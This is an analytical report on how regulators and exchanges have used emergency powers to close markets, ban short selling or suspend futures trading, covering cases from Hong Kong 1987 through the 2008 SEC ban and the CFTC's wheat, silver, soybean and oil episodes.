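When trading resumed, the Dow Jones index of large companies fell by 684.81 points, then its biggest one-day fall in points. It closed at 8,920, down about 7 per cent, and Nasdaq's index fell almost as much. Airline shares fell most. The trading systems handled record volumes without failing. In *NYSE*, Chetwynd (2001) reported that most traders were relieved to have avoided a meltdown.

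Pitt also argued that the delay had given investors time to reflect and that there had been no panic selling. That may be true, but one day of trading can't establish it. PBS NewsHour's *New York Stock Exchange Reopens to Sharp Losses* (2001) notes that the Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate from 3.5 to 3 per cent that same morning. Large companies had also announced plans to buy their own shares, and the SEC had just made that easier. Nobody can separate the effect of the delay from that of these measures.

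No one knows how a Thursday or Friday opening would have gone. Prices might have fallen further because so many brokers were missing, or by about the same 7 per cent, since airlines had lost business and corporate profits were already weak before the attacks. The smooth reopening is better evidence that the testing helped, because untested lines could easily have failed under record volumes.

### Hong Kong's four days in October 1987

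The committee that governed the Hong Kong stock exchange closed it in October 1987 because prices were falling. On Monday 19 October the Hang Seng share index fell by 11.1 per cent, and the New York market fell by 22.6 per cent overnight. At 8:30 the next morning the committee held an emergency meeting and suspended trading for the rest of the week. It cited the danger of panic selling and bank runs, a backlog of more than 250,000 unsettled trades, and doubts about whether its member brokers had enough cash. Government officials had questioned the length of the closure, but the committee went ahead.

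The best account comes from an official inquiry led by Ian Hay Davison. The Securities and Futures Commission, the regulator created after the crisis, has reprinted extracts from it. The inquiry described a more dangerous problem in the futures market, which had also closed. Investors who had bet on rising prices owed margin, and many defaulted. Of HK$382 million due after Monday's trading, HK$108 million was still unpaid at the close. A guarantee company was supposed to cover such defaults, but it had only about HK$22.5 million in capital and reserves.

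The guarantee company's failure would have hit the stock market too. Other investors had sold futures to protect shares worth HK$5 billion to HK$6 billion against a fall, and they would have had to sell the shares if the futures were not going to pay. Over the weekend the government, banks and brokers put together a HK$2 billion loan for the company, and the investors promised not to sell those shares unless they also closed out the futures.

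Both markets reopened on Monday 26 October, and the Hang Seng fell by 33 per cent that day. That evening the government and three banks arranged another HK$2 billion, but the guarantee company never needed it. The company drew HK$1.795 billion of the first loan.

The closure alone does not explain the 33 per cent fall, because share prices had fallen around the world while Hong Kong was shut and prices there had yet to adjust. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Hong Kong stock market and exchange rate* (1988) records that British officials' contacts in the City of London considered the closure a mistake but thought the fall in the index was not much different from falls elsewhere. The closure did damage Hong Kong's reputation, because it was the only major financial centre to shut. It also prevented savers from withdrawing their money, as all but two of the companies running unit trusts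 (pooled investment funds) stopped paying out that week.

The Hong Kong committee set the four-day closure on Tuesday morning, and the government learned only later that day that the guarantee company might fail. The closure gave time to arrange the loan, without which the futures market could not have reopened safely, but that was not why the committee had closed the exchange. Bankers had to find enough money to make a date already chosen workable, whereas in New York the participants chose the date after they had found out what was broken.

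The people who made the decision also answered to fewer outsiders. The Davison inquiry found that an inside group had treated the exchange "as a private club rather than a public utility", and that the official supervisors had lost the initiative to the exchange's forceful leaders. The committee acted partly for its own members when it counted their shortage of cash as a reason to close. In January 1988 the authorities arrested Ronald Li, the exchange's chairman during the crash, and charged him with accepting a benefit over the approval of a new share issue. The charge did not concern the closure, but it gave people less reason to trust the exchange's judgement.

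### Hurricane Sandy and the untested backup

New York's stock markets closed for physical reasons again in October 2012, but this time the NYSE had a plan for staying open. Shortly after 4 p.m. on Sunday 28 October, as Hurricane Sandy approached, it announced that it would close its floor and trade electronically, an arrangement it had proposed in 2009 but never used.

The NYSE's biggest customers opposed the plan on a conference call at 6:30 p.m., saying that the risk of malfunctions was too great, according to Treasury & Risk. Some brokers had not taken part in the last test of the plan, in March, and preparing for it would have meant sending programmers into the city that night. An hour later, on a call with at least 100 people, banks and brokers unanimously pressed for the markets to close. SEC officials joined the calls and did not object. At about 11 p.m. the markets announced that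 they would stay shut. The SEC's spokesman described the decision much as Pitt had in 2001, saying that the markets and their participants had made it "in consultation with the SEC", according to Newsday's *All U.S. securities trading canceled Monday*.

The markets stayed closed on Monday and Tuesday and reopened on Wednesday 31 October. The NYSE's building had not flooded, and its headquarters could run on backup power. The S&P 500 ended the day almost unchanged, on trading volume 7 per cent above its three-month average. The storm had given investors much less reason to change their minds about the value of American companies than the events of 1987 or 2001 had, so this result doesn't show that two-day closures are harmless in general.

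The brokers' objection was reasonable on that Sunday night, because a failed opening could have been worse than none. It was also convenient for them, since they were asking to close the market partly because some of them had not prepared for the plan that would have kept it open. Fortune points out that Wall Street firms still had many of their bond traders come in on Monday, and quotes a market consultant who thought stocks could have traded electronically. The article also suggests that large banks had a commercial interest in protecting the NYSE's position from newer rivals, but this is speculation.

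In 2014 the SEC addressed the lack of preparation by adopting Regulation SCI, a set of rules for the computer systems behind the markets. BakerHostetler's *SEC Adopts Rules to Improve Systems Compliance and Integrity* explains that exchanges and clearing agencies must keep backup systems in different places and have plans to resume trading by the next business day after a wide-scale disruption.

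## What did the 2008 ban on short selling achieve?

In 2001 the SEC turned down requests to ban short sales. Seven years later, during the financial crisis, it used the same emergency power to ban most short sales of nearly 1,000 stocks, mainly those of financial companies. The ban lasted 14 trading days. By the end of the year, the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, said he regretted it.

Short sellers had been under attack since March 2008, when the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed and some commentators blamed them. The SEC's response was unusual, according to *Regulatory Politics and Short Selling* by Erik Sirri, who ran the agency's division for trading rules at the time. For several years the SEC had mostly been loosening its price restrictions on short selling. In July 2007 it had repealed the "uptick rule", which since 1938 had limited short sales while a stock's price was falling.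 But between July 2008 and April 2009 it took more than 15 actions restricting short selling, many without public comment.

The SEC's first emergency order, issued on 15 July 2008, covered the shares of 19 firms: the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and 17 large dealers in US government bonds. It still allowed short selling, but each seller had to borrow or reserve the shares first. Normally a short seller needs only good reason to think he can borrow the shares in time to deliver them, so several sellers may be counting on the same shares. The SEC was trying to stop "naked" short selling, in which the seller has not borrowed the shares and may fail to deliver them.

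The order took effect on 21 July, and eight days later the SEC extended it to 12 August after consulting the Treasury and the Federal Reserve. The SEC justified the extension by pointing out that the Federal Reserve had already found "unusual and exigent circumstances" when it set up emergency loans for the same dealers.

### A ban written overnight

In mid-September the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed and the government rescued the insurer AIG. On 17 September the SEC tightened the delivery rules for short sales of all US stocks. The next day Senator John McCain, then running for president, called for Cox to be fired. Within hours the SEC (2008) published Cox's reply, which listed what the agency had done about naked short selling.

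Also on the 18th, Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) banned short sales of 32 financial stocks. The SEC's commissioners met late that night, and their ban took effect at 12:01 a.m. on Friday 19 September, leaving traders only hours to prepare.

In its announcement, the SEC (2008) acknowledged that short selling normally makes prices more accurate and trading easier. But it said that "unbridled" short selling seemed to be driving down financial companies' share prices for reasons unrelated to the companies' true value. Such companies depend on the confidence of the firms they trade with. In the order itself, the SEC argued that a falling share price raises questions about a company's finances, and that these questions can cause a crisis of confidence even if nothing else is wrong.

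The commissioners had to start revising the order almost at once, partly because the list was supposed to name 799 companies but contained only 797. On Sunday 21 September the SEC (2008) handed the choice of companies to the exchanges. It gave them categories to apply, such as banks, brokers and insurers, and let companies opt out. The NYSE added 32 stocks on Monday and 44 on Tuesday. Many belonged to financial companies that the SEC had overlooked, but the exchange also added General Motors and General Electric because they had large finance businesses. The lists eventually contained 931 stocks. Eight companies asked to leave, including a few brokers and asset managers that earned some of their income from short selling.

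Market makers posed another problem. A put option (an option to sell) gains value when the stock falls, so a market maker that has sold one protects itself against a fall by selling the stock short. The original order exempted market makers in stocks but gave market makers in options only a further 24 hours. The Sunday amendments extended the options exemption for as long as the ban lasted. To keep investors from using options to get around the ban, the SEC added that a market maker could not sell short if it knew that its customer was increasing a bet against the company. Because this restriction applied only to market makers that knew, it gave them a good reason not to ask what their customers were doing.

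On 2 October the SEC extended the ban until three business days after the President signed the bank rescue bill, or until 17 October if that came first. President Bush signed the bill the next day, so the ban ended at 11:59 p.m. on Wednesday 8 October.

### The cost to other traders

*Shackling Short Sellers* (Boehmer, Jones and Zhang, 2013) is the most detailed study of the American ban. It pairs each of 727 stocks that were under the ban at some point with a similar stock that never was. The stocks in each pair traded on the same exchange, were close in market value and trading volume, and either both had listed options or neither did. The study then compares the gap between the two stocks during the ban with the gap at other times from August to October 2008. This removes the effect of anything that hit both stocks alike, such as the general panic.

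The study's main measure of market quality was the effective spread, which is twice the distance between a trade's price and the midpoint of the best bid and offer, as a percentage of the midpoint. If the best bid is $19.90 and the best offer $20.10, the midpoint is $20. Someone who buys at $20.05 pays an effective spread of 0.5 per cent, roughly the cost of buying the shares and selling them again on the same terms. The study also measured price impact, which is how far the midpoint moves in the direction of a trade over the next five minutes. If the midpoint rises to $20.02 after the purchase, the price impact is 0.1 per cent.

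Among the 665 stocks on the SEC's original list, the average effective spread rose from 2.78 per cent before the ban to 4.26 per cent during it. The average for their matches rose from 2.56 to 3.62 per cent, so the banned stocks' spreads widened by 0.42 percentage points more. Across all 727 pairs, after adjusting for changes in trading volume, price swings and other differences, the estimated effect was 0.35 points. That adds about $35 to the cost of buying and reselling $10,000 of shares.

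The effects varied a lot with the size of the company:

| Companies by size | Median market value, end of 2007 | Change in short sales' share of trading (percentage points) | Change in effective spread (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest quarter | $47 million | −3.0 | No significant change |
| Second quarter | $139 million | −3.4 | +0.65 |
| Third quarter | $481 million | −13.6 | +0.57 |
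| Largest quarter | $4.9 billion | −19.9 | +0.35 |

Among the largest quarter of the banned stocks, short sales fell from 28.2 per cent of trading to 6.6 per cent, a drop of 77 per cent. The 0.35-point increase was also large for these stocks, which are normally cheap to trade. Their spreads averaged 0.76 per cent during the ban and 0.29 per cent otherwise, while their matches' spreads rose only from 0.23 to 0.30 per cent. Price impact increased in every group except the smallest companies. Daily price swings also grew more in the larger banned stocks than in their matches, but the researchers put little weight on this because news about banks was so turbulent.

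That turbulence could also have widened spreads, since most of the banned stocks belonged to financial companies and most of the matches did not. Boehmer and colleagues checked the result in three ways. For stocks that joined the list late, many of them industrial companies, spreads widened by 0.33 points. When they compared only companies in the same industry, the effect shrank to 0.10 points and was barely significant, but only 62 pairs remained. When the ban ended, spreads on the largest banned stocks narrowed relative to their matches, by 0.17 points in the first week and by 0.30 points by the third. Given the late additions and the timing of the recovery, bank news alone probably doesn't explain the wider spreads.

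Trading became more expensive during the ban, though economists had reason to expect the opposite. Short sellers tend to be well informed, and a dealer who trades with better-informed people usually loses money and sets a wide spread to make up for it, so removing short sellers could have made trading cheaper. Boehmer and colleagues think it became more expensive because many of the excluded traders were unofficial market makers. These were often algorithmic trading firms that offered to sell shares to anyone who wanted to buy, but had no exemption because they were not registered as market makers. The registered firms that remained faced less competition, and a standard estimate of their trading profits rose.

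The study supports this explanation only in part. Short sellers who could still trade were in more of a hurry and paid wider spreads, which fits the idea that the patient ones had left. But if algorithmic firms were so important, stocks with more algorithmic trading should have suffered more, and among larger companies they did not. This test used only a rough measure of algorithmic trading, the share of trading on one exchange that algorithmic traders favoured. The table also shows that spreads widened most in the second-smallest group, where short selling hardly fell, which fits the explanation poorly.

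### Did the ban hold up share prices?

The SEC wanted to stop financial shares from falling without good reason. On the first day of the ban, the stocks on its list rose by 6.68 per cent on average, against 3.48 per cent for their matches. But that same day Treasury secretary Henry Paulson announced what became the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), a $700 billion plan to buy banks' bad assets. Bank shares would probably have jumped on that news even without the ban. Comparing the listed stocks with their matches cannot separate the effect of the ban from that of the rescue, because a bank rescue was worth much more to the listed companies than to their mostly non-financial matches.

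In theory, we can tell them apart by looking at prices after the ban. A ban on short sales keeps out pessimists who don't already own the stock. If that pushes the price too high, the price should drop when they are allowed back in, whereas a government subsidy should raise the price permanently. When short selling resumed on 9 October, there was no such drop, and by the end of 2008 the banned stocks had outperformed their matches by about 30 per cent. Boehmer and colleagues consider this a reasonable estimate of the value of government support, which they put at $1.1 trillion. That figure is very rough, because the 30 per cent is an average that counts a tiny bank as much as Citigroup, but they multiply it by the combined value of all the companies, most of which comes from the largest ones.

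The 62 stocks in the sample that joined the list late did no better than their matched stocks on 19 September, before the ban covered them, and did worse throughout the ban. This is useful evidence that a ban does not automatically raise prices. But most of these companies were not banks, so the result may not apply to banks. Some of the companies may also have alarmed investors by asking for protection.

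An early version of *Shackling Short Sellers* (Boehmer, Jones and Zhang, 2009) reported that prices of banned stocks "increase sharply" but that it was difficult to attribute the rise to the ban. By October 2012 the abstract described prices as appearing "unaffected by the ban", and the published article kept that wording. The initial jump was still in the data, but the researchers had become surer that the rescue explained it, partly because the gain had lasted. The sample had also grown from 465 banned stocks to 727, with many more small companies. The reported fall in short selling rose from 65 to 77 per cent, but the first figure was for the whole sample and the second only for large companies.

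The earlier wording describes the evidence better. The ban probably did not inflate prices for long, but nobody can tell how bank shares would have performed that Friday with the rescue but without the ban.

### Evidence from 30 countries

Many other regulators restricted short selling during the crisis, often without announcing a bank rescue on the same day. *Short-Selling Bans around the World* (Beber and Pagano, 2011) covers 16,491 stocks in 30 countries from January 2008 to June 2009. Some countries banned short sales of every stock, others only of financial stocks, and the bans started and ended on different dates. Beber and Pagano could therefore compare each stock with and without a ban, while allowing for days when trading became harder everywhere.

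They found that bans widened bid-ask spreads and slowed the rate at which prices took in news, especially bad news. Bans did not support prices anywhere except possibly in the United States, where the rescue may explain the difference. Requiring short sellers to disclose their positions was associated with easier trading. This suggests that a regulator worried about short selling can learn more about it without stopping it, although disclosure would do little against a panic already under way.

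Beber and Pagano found the greatest harm in small companies, but in the American study the smallest companies were not harmed. Boehmer and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the mix of countries in the international data. Japan and South Korea, which banned short sales of all stocks for more than seven months, together account for 62 per cent of the ban days in that data, while the United States accounts for about 1 per cent. The international averages therefore reflect long, general bans more than a short one aimed at banks.

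In theory, pessimistic investors could have got around the ban by buying put options on bank shares. The market makers who sold the options would then have shorted the shares, putting much the same pressure on the price. Little of this seems to have happened in large American stocks, where total short selling, including by market makers, fell by 77 per cent. Boehmer and colleagues also cite a 2011 study by Robert Battalio and Paul Schultz, which found that trading in options on financial stocks did not change much during the ban.

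Options may still have made bans less harmful. In the international data, spreads widened more for stocks without listed options than for those with them. Beber and Pagano infer that options gave investors another way to act on a negative view.

### Why officials acted anyway

Officials feared a run on the banks. A bank relies on short-term loans that it has to keep renewing. If its share price falls sharply, lenders may wonder what the sellers know and refuse to renew. The bank must then sell assets in a hurry or fail, even if it was sound to begin with, and the short sellers turn out to have been right. The FSA called this a "self-fulfilling loop" in a passage quoted at the start of *Short Selling Bans and Bank Stability*, a later study that Pagano co-wrote. European regulators have since given the same reason for other bans.

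If a ban can break this loop, somewhat wider spreads are worth accepting, because an extra $35 on a $10,000 trade matters much less than the failure of a large bank. The usual argument for short sellers, that they expose overvalued companies, is also weaker when their selling can ruin a sound one. Studies of spreads cannot show whether the ban prevented a run.

The officials also had very little time. Cox told the Washington Post in December 2008 that Paulson and Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, had put him under intense pressure. In an extract reproduced in Wrightson's *Christopher Cox*, he said they believed that without immediate action the banks could fail and "there would be nothing left to save". But the commissioners set an end date, and in October they tied it to the signing of the rescue bill. This was a good choice, because the ban was meant to protect the banks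 only until the government could support them directly.

Even so, the SEC had little evidence that short sellers were the cause. Sirri notes that exchanges publish lists of stocks in which sellers persistently fail to deliver shares, a common sign of naked short selling. The NYSE's list for 12 September 2008, just before Lehman failed, included neither Lehman nor AIG, Citigroup, Morgan Stanley or Goldman Sachs. This mainly weakens the case for the earlier measures on naked short selling, since short sellers who borrow their shares can also push a price down. But Sirri found nothing in the SEC's orders to justify the claim that abusive short selling was distorting prices. He thinks political pressure is a more likely explanation for the sudden change of policy.

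The ban also did not stop bank shares from falling. Barr (2008) reported in Fortune that shares in banks, brokers and insurers lost a quarter of their value over the three weeks. They might have fallen further without the ban, but the ban was meant to keep share prices from frightening lenders, and a fall of a quarter is large enough to frighten them. If anything saved the banks, it was much more likely to have been government money.

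Cox came to much the same view, and in the Washington Post interview he called the ban the biggest mistake of his time as chairman. A week later he told Reuters, in a story reprinted by the blog Hedge Fund Assembly (2009), that "on balance the commission would not do it again" because the costs appeared to outweigh the benefits. He was relying on early findings from the SEC's economists that trading had become harder, and he warned that the full effects might take years to understand. Later research has confirmed the cost to other traders but has not measured the benefit that Paulson and Bernanke had in mind.

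### Choosing who has to stop

A trading halt in Citigroup's shares would have stopped everyone from trading them. The ban on short selling was milder, since owners could still sell, but the SEC had to know much more to do it well. Officials who halt a stock need to judge that trading in it has become dangerous, but to exclude only some traders, they also need to know which ones are causing the danger, what else those traders do for the market, and who will take their place.

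The SEC knew too little about all three. It wanted to stop aggressive bets against banks, but the ban probably also removed firms that made trading cheaper for everyone else. The SEC exempted official market makers because their status was easy to check, although unregistered firms were doing some of the same work.

A ban with no exemptions would have had its own problems. When the NYSE banned all short sales in September 1931, including those by market makers, buyers pushed prices up because they knew that hardly anyone could sell to them. A selective ban needs exemptions, and each one gives a commercial advantage to whoever qualifies.

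The power to choose who must stop therefore needs stronger safeguards than the power to stop everyone. Section 12(k) does not require the SEC to show that the people it restricts are causing the emergency, or to consult the Treasury or the Federal Reserve before a ban like this one. Consultation would have added little protection in 2008, because both agencies were pressing for the ban.

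## When have the CFTC and futures exchanges used their emergency powers?

The CFTC, which regulates futures, gives its emergency orders to exchanges, which apply them to traders. The SEC's 2008 ban on short sales, by contrast, bound every trader in the country directly. The CFTC's power comes from Section 8a(9) of the Commodity Exchange Act (*Registration of commodity dealers and associated persons; regulation of registered entities* in the U.S. Code). To use it, the CFTC needs only "reason to believe that an emergency exists".

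An emergency can be an actual or threatened manipulation or "corner", in which someone controls so much of the deliverable supply of a commodity that they can dictate its futures price. It can also be an act of the US or a foreign government that affects a commodity, or any other major disturbance that "prevents the market from accurately reflecting the forces of supply and demand". The CFTC therefore can't act just because prices have fallen steeply. Unless a government act has affected the commodity, the CFTC has to believe that something is distorting the price.

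The act mentions two remedies, temporary margin levels and limits on the size of traders' positions, but allows others. *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz on Recent Trading* (2020) lists several. The CFTC can postpone a contract's expiry, allow more time for delivery, restrict traders to closing existing positions, or order them to close those positions.

| | CFTC, Section 8a(9) | SEC emergency order, Section 12(k) |
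|---|---|---|
| Legal test | Reason to believe that an emergency exists | An emergency, and a finding that the order is necessary |
| What counts as an emergency | Manipulation or a corner, actual or threatened; a government act affecting a commodity; another major disturbance that distorts prices | A major disturbance, or in some cases the threat of one, in securities prices generally, in clearing, or in the working of the securities industry |
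| How it works | The CFTC directs an exchange or another registered body to act | The SEC changes the rules itself |
| Time limit | None stated | 10 business days, or 30 calendar days in total with an extension |
| President's role | None stated | Can end the order |
| Court review | Federal court of appeals only, on the information the agency had at the time | The same |

The missing time limit matters less than it seems when the trouble is in a single futures contract, because the contract soon expires anyway.

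### The March 1979 wheat contract

The buyer of a wheat futures contract (the "long") agrees to take delivery of wheat, and the seller (the "short") agrees to deliver it. Most traders never handle any wheat because they close their positions before the contract expires by making the opposite trade. A short who has not done so must find wheat of the right grade in an approved warehouse.

Suppose the shorts still owe 10 million bushels of wheat and the warehouses hold only 6 million. The shorts who cannot find wheat can get out of their contracts only by buying from the longs. If a few traders hold most of the long contracts, those traders can set the price.

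The CFTC feared something like this in March 1979. Judge William Campbell (1979) set out its findings in *Board of Trade of City of Chicago v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, a case before the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. On Thursday 15 March, the March wheat contract on the Chicago Board of Trade had four trading days left. A small number of speculators, whom the opinion does not name, held more than 80 per cent of the outstanding long contracts, and their share was growing as other holders got out. Their contracts covered far more wheat than was in place for delivery. Some of that wheat was of the wrong variety or grade, and commercial users owned or had reserved some of the rest. More wheat could not easily be brought in because transport and warehouse space were short.

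With so little wheat available, the speculators would soon have been able to squeeze the shorts if they wanted to. The CFTC did not claim that they had already cornered the market, and they might simply have expected wheat prices to rise.

On Thursday, the CFTC ordered the exchange to suspend Friday's trading in the contract, and the exchange complied. On Friday afternoon, its president told the CFTC that the exchange had declared its own emergency and would let traders close positions but not open new ones, except for sales by people who meant to deliver wheat. When the CFTC asked what reason the exchange would announce, he said the true reason was the trading day lost to the CFTC's suspension. The CFTC found this unacceptable, and the exchange cited "various factors" instead.

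That evening the CFTC went further and cancelled the three remaining trading days. Shorts could still deliver wheat until the end of the month, at Thursday's settlement price, and every contract still open on 30 March would be settled at that price. This would have removed any reward for a squeeze, since a short who could not find wheat would pay no more than Thursday's price. It would also have stopped honest buyers from gaining if the price of wheat rose for ordinary reasons.

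The exchange sued on Saturday. At a hearing on Sunday it called five witnesses, whose testimony tended to show there was no emergency. The CFTC offered no evidence, because it maintained that no court could review its decision. Judge Grady blocked the order. On Monday an appeals panel refused to lift his injunction, saying it had seen nothing to support the CFTC's finding. The injunction stayed in force until the contract expired on Wednesday.

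### Could a court overrule the finding of an emergency?

The CFTC won its appeal in September, six months too late to affect the wheat contract. The Seventh Circuit decided the case anyway, relying partly on *SEC v. Sloan*, because another short-lived order could easily lead to the same dispute.

American courts normally review what federal agencies do, unless Congress has ruled out review or left the matter to the agency's discretion. Section 8a(9) did not mention review at the time, so Campbell had to infer what Congress wanted. He relied on the section's wording, which required the CFTC itself to have "reason to believe" there was an emergency and left the remedy to its "judgment". He also pointed out that Congress had expressly provided for court review of the CFTC's ordinary enforcement cases, but not in Section 8a(9).

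The exchange made the good argument that Congress had defined an emergency narrowly, so a judge could compare the facts with the definition. Campbell answered that Congress had left "manipulation" and "corner" undefined and had trusted the CFTC to use its expertise to detect them. That answer is not very convincing, because courts review the CFTC's findings of manipulation in ordinary cases, where the agency has no less expertise.

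His argument from legislative history is stronger. In 1974 the Senate's agriculture committee wanted to require the CFTC to find, before acting, that the emergency was doing more harm than the remedy would. House and Senate negotiators removed this requirement because the CFTC might not be able to make that judgement at the start of an emergency. If the agency with the surveillance data could not decide this in time, a judge on a Sunday was unlikely to do better.

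The ruling still left a few grounds for a challenge. The CFTC conceded that courts could review an order that was unconstitutional, plainly contrary to the statute, or issued in bad faith. Courts would not have overturned an order issued in good faith merely because it was unwise.

Congress reversed the result in 1982. *A review of the CFTC's emergency powers*, a 2022 analysis by the law firm Reed Smith, quotes the House committee's explanation that judges needed some say "to avoid an abuse of administrative powers". The committee also did not want litigation to prevent the CFTC from responding to an emergency. The resulting rule, still in force, allows only a federal appeals court to review an order, and the court can pause the order only on the same strict conditions that protect the SEC's emergency orders.

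Under that rule the wheat order would probably have lasted through the three days that mattered. The exchange could not have taken the case to Judge Grady. Its five witnesses would have made little difference, because the court examines the information the CFTC had when it decided. But the CFTC could not safely have stayed silent, because it would have had to show the judges the position reports and warehouse figures behind its findings.

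### Grain and silver in 1980

The CFTC's next emergency arose from foreign policy rather than manipulation. On the evening of Friday 4 January 1980, President Carter announced an embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union in response to its invasion of Afghanistan. That Sunday, the CFTC suspended futures trading for two days in wheat, corn, oats, soybean meal and soybean oil on four exchanges, according to the agency's history of the decade.

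This decision was simpler than the one on wheat. An act of the United States affecting a commodity is an emergency by definition, so the CFTC did not have to work out who held which contracts or whether a price was false. Traders had all heard the news but did not yet know how much grain would go unsold or what the government would do for farmers, and a short suspension gave them time to find out. The CFTC also set the length in advance, and two days was short enough that most farmers and grain merchants could wait to hedge (use futures to protect themselves against price changes).

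That same month, the Commodity Exchange in New York (COMEX) restricted trading in silver. Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt, brothers from a rich Texan family, had bought enormous amounts of silver and silver futures as the price rose. COMEX, where much of the trading took place, first limited the number of contracts that one trader could hold. On 21 January, a few days after silver reached a record of about $50 an ounce, it allowed trading only for liquidation, meaning that traders could close positions but not open them.

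A liquidation-only rule favours the shorts because it keeps new buyers out. A long who wants to sell can find a buyer only among shorts who are closing their own positions, and with less demand, the price tends to fall. That was a reasonable result if the Hunts had driven the price up artificially, as the CFTC alleged when it brought manipulation charges in 1985. The rule also transferred money from one group of COMEX's customers to another, so it mattered a great deal whether the people who voted for it held contracts themselves.

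By 27 March the price had fallen below $11, and the Hunts could no longer meet their brokers' demands for margin. The next day the CFTC voted not to suspend trading in silver futures. In its history, the agency mentions only "careful consideration of a host of market factors" as the basis for the decision.

Letting silver trading continue was probably the right decision under Section 8a(9). If manipulation had pushed silver up to $50, a fall would bring the price closer to what supply and demand could support. A suspension would also have made it harder for brokers to close the positions of customers who could not pay, and would have left everyone else unsure what silver was worth. The commissioners could not rule out that a broker would fail while prices kept falling, but they accepted that risk even though a suspension would have made them look decisive.

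The case for emergency action was stronger in January, when the price was still far too high. COMEX acted then, and the CFTC let it. After that, exchanges usually took the emergency action and the CFTC left it to them.

### How the Chicago Board of Trade acted in 1989

The July 1989 soybean contract posed much the same danger as wheat had ten years earlier, but this time the exchange gave the order. GAO's *Chicago Futures Market* (1990) reports that subsidiaries of Ferruzzi, an Italian company, held a large long position. Speculators could hold contracts for no more than 3 million bushels, but companies that were hedging could hold more, and Ferruzzi was treating its contracts as a hedge for the soybeans it expected to process.

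The CFTC and the exchange began studying the contract in early June. They compared futures prices with cash prices, and large traders' positions with the soybeans available for delivery. Between 25 May and 11 July, the CFTC asked Ferruzzi at least ten times to reduce its position, and the exchange asked at least six times in meetings and letters, in addition to many telephone calls. On 10 July the exchange received a letter from Ferruzzi indicating that it would not cooperate.

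The next day the exchange's board ordered every trader holding more than 3 million bushels to cut their position to 1 million by the end of trading on 20 July. Trading continued. Because the order applied to everyone above the limit, the board did not have to accuse Ferruzzi of anything. The CFTC said the contract expired in an orderly way, but the order may not have been necessary. Also on 11 July, the CFTC had told Ferruzzi that it would not accept these contracts as hedging during the last three trading days, and a CFTC official told GAO that this alone would have forced Ferruzzi to reduce its position substantially.

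The exchange had a set procedure for such decisions. Its staff briefed a Business Conduct Committee at least weekly. The committee could recommend emergency action, and the board could declare an emergency if two-thirds of the members voting agreed. Because early knowledge of the order would have been valuable, the exchange gave committee members sensitive information only orally and required them to sign confidentiality oaths. The board met at 2:15 p.m., an hour after trading had closed. GAO found that, as far as the records showed, the exchange had followed these steps, but it had kept no record of how it applied its confidentiality practices to its own staff.

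The board also consisted largely of people who worked in the markets it governed. The exchange made members leave emergency meetings if they owned or controlled any position in the contract under discussion. GAO confirmed from CFTC data that every committee and board member with a position in July soybeans had stayed out of the meetings.

This rule was easy to apply, but it did not cover a member who held no July soybeans himself but whose firm, or its customers, held millions of bushels. In 1989 and 1990 Congress considered two ways to close this gap. A House bill would have barred members from voting if they or their firms had "a direct financial interest" in the action. A Senate bill would have required the exchange to examine the positions of members' firms and those firms' customers, but let it decide who had to leave. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange already did something similar.

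The Chicago Board of Trade objected that strict exclusion would remove the people who knew most about the market. GAO applied the House rule to the soybean vote. Excluding members whose firms had positions in the July contract, whether their own or their customers', would not have changed the result. But if the rule had also covered contracts for other months and physical soybeans, too few members would have remained to hold a valid meeting. An exchange with enough directors from outside the industry could still hold one, though those directors will know less about soybeans.

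These rules are backed by a test from the courts, which have held that exchange directors, governors or officers decide in bad faith if they act in their own interest and for personal gain. The test concerns motive, so a trader who lost money because of an emergency order cannot win just by showing that the order was a mistake. This protects directors who have to decide quickly, but it helps traders little unless they can discover what the directors owned. A record of who left the room, and why, is useful to both directors and traders.

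### What exchanges must do now

Exchanges still have more freedom to declare an emergency than the CFTC does. The CFTC's Regulation 40.1 defines an emergency as any circumstance that the exchange's governing board believes requires immediate action and may threaten fair and orderly trading, delivery, or the collection of payments. Regulation 40.6 requires the exchange to file its emergency rule with the CFTC before applying it if practicable, and otherwise within 24 hours afterwards. The CFTC can stay the rule for a 90-day review, including 30 days for public comment, if the rule raises new or complex issues or may be unlawful.

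Exchanges also need emergency powers in their own rulebooks before an emergency begins. In 2020 the CFTC reminded them that their rules must allow them to liquidate or transfer open positions, or to suspend trading in a contract, as Oil & Gas 360's *U.S. commodities regulator warns of more volatility, possible negative prices* reported.

### Forty years of restraint

According to Reed Smith, the CFTC had used Section 8a(9) only four times by 2022: for potatoes in 1976, coffee in 1977, wheat in 1979 and grain in 1980. By the CFTC's own account, the coffee order led to an orderly reduction in open contracts. In 2012 a group of senators blamed speculators for high oil prices and pressed the CFTC's chairman, Gary Gensler, to use the power, but he refused. The CFTC also had not announced any plan to use it in March 2022, when the war in Ukraine had driven up grain prices and the London Metal Exchange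 had halted nickel trading.

One reason for this restraint is that exchanges can usually act first. CFTC officials told GAO that they expected exchanges to take any necessary action, partly because exchanges had broader powers. Berkovitz adds that the CFTC worked with the exchanges before each of its four interventions. If it did, the cooperation over wheat was limited, since the exchange sued within two days.

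Another argument is that traders will stop relying on futures prices if the government may change them. Terry Duffy, the chief executive of CME Group, which runs the US oil futures exchange, made this argument in March 2026. The Treasury was reportedly considering intervening in the futures market to lower oil prices during a war with Iran. Duffy warned of a "biblical disaster" if investors lost confidence in market prices, according to Raw Story's *Oil industry giant warns against the Trump admin's plan* (2026). His company earns fees from that market, but he had a point. An airline that buys oil futures to protect itself against expensive fuel loses that protection if officials push futures prices down while fuel stays expensive.

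The argument against restraint is that a market can fail while the regulator holds back. On 20 April 2020, with oil demand collapsing in the pandemic and storage nearly full, the US crude oil contract for May delivery opened at $17.73 a barrel and closed at minus $37.63. Holders with nowhere to store the oil were paying others to take their contracts. About $40 of the fall came in the last 20 minutes, when there were hardly any buyers. The contract settled at $13.86 the next day, its last day of trading.

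Reed Smith reports that the CFTC and the exchanges considered emergency action during the pandemic but decided against it because they thought the markets were pricing contracts correctly under the conditions. Berkovitz was less sure, and wrote soon afterwards that the price had become disconnected from the physical oil market and that a contract in that state cannot serve its purpose. A rebound of more than $50 in a day supports his view. But a suspension on the afternoon of 20 April would have left people who could not store oil with even less time to get out of their contracts, so the CFTC would also have had to postpone the expiry or fix a price. The better time to act was some days earlier, when officials could already see that storage was running out.

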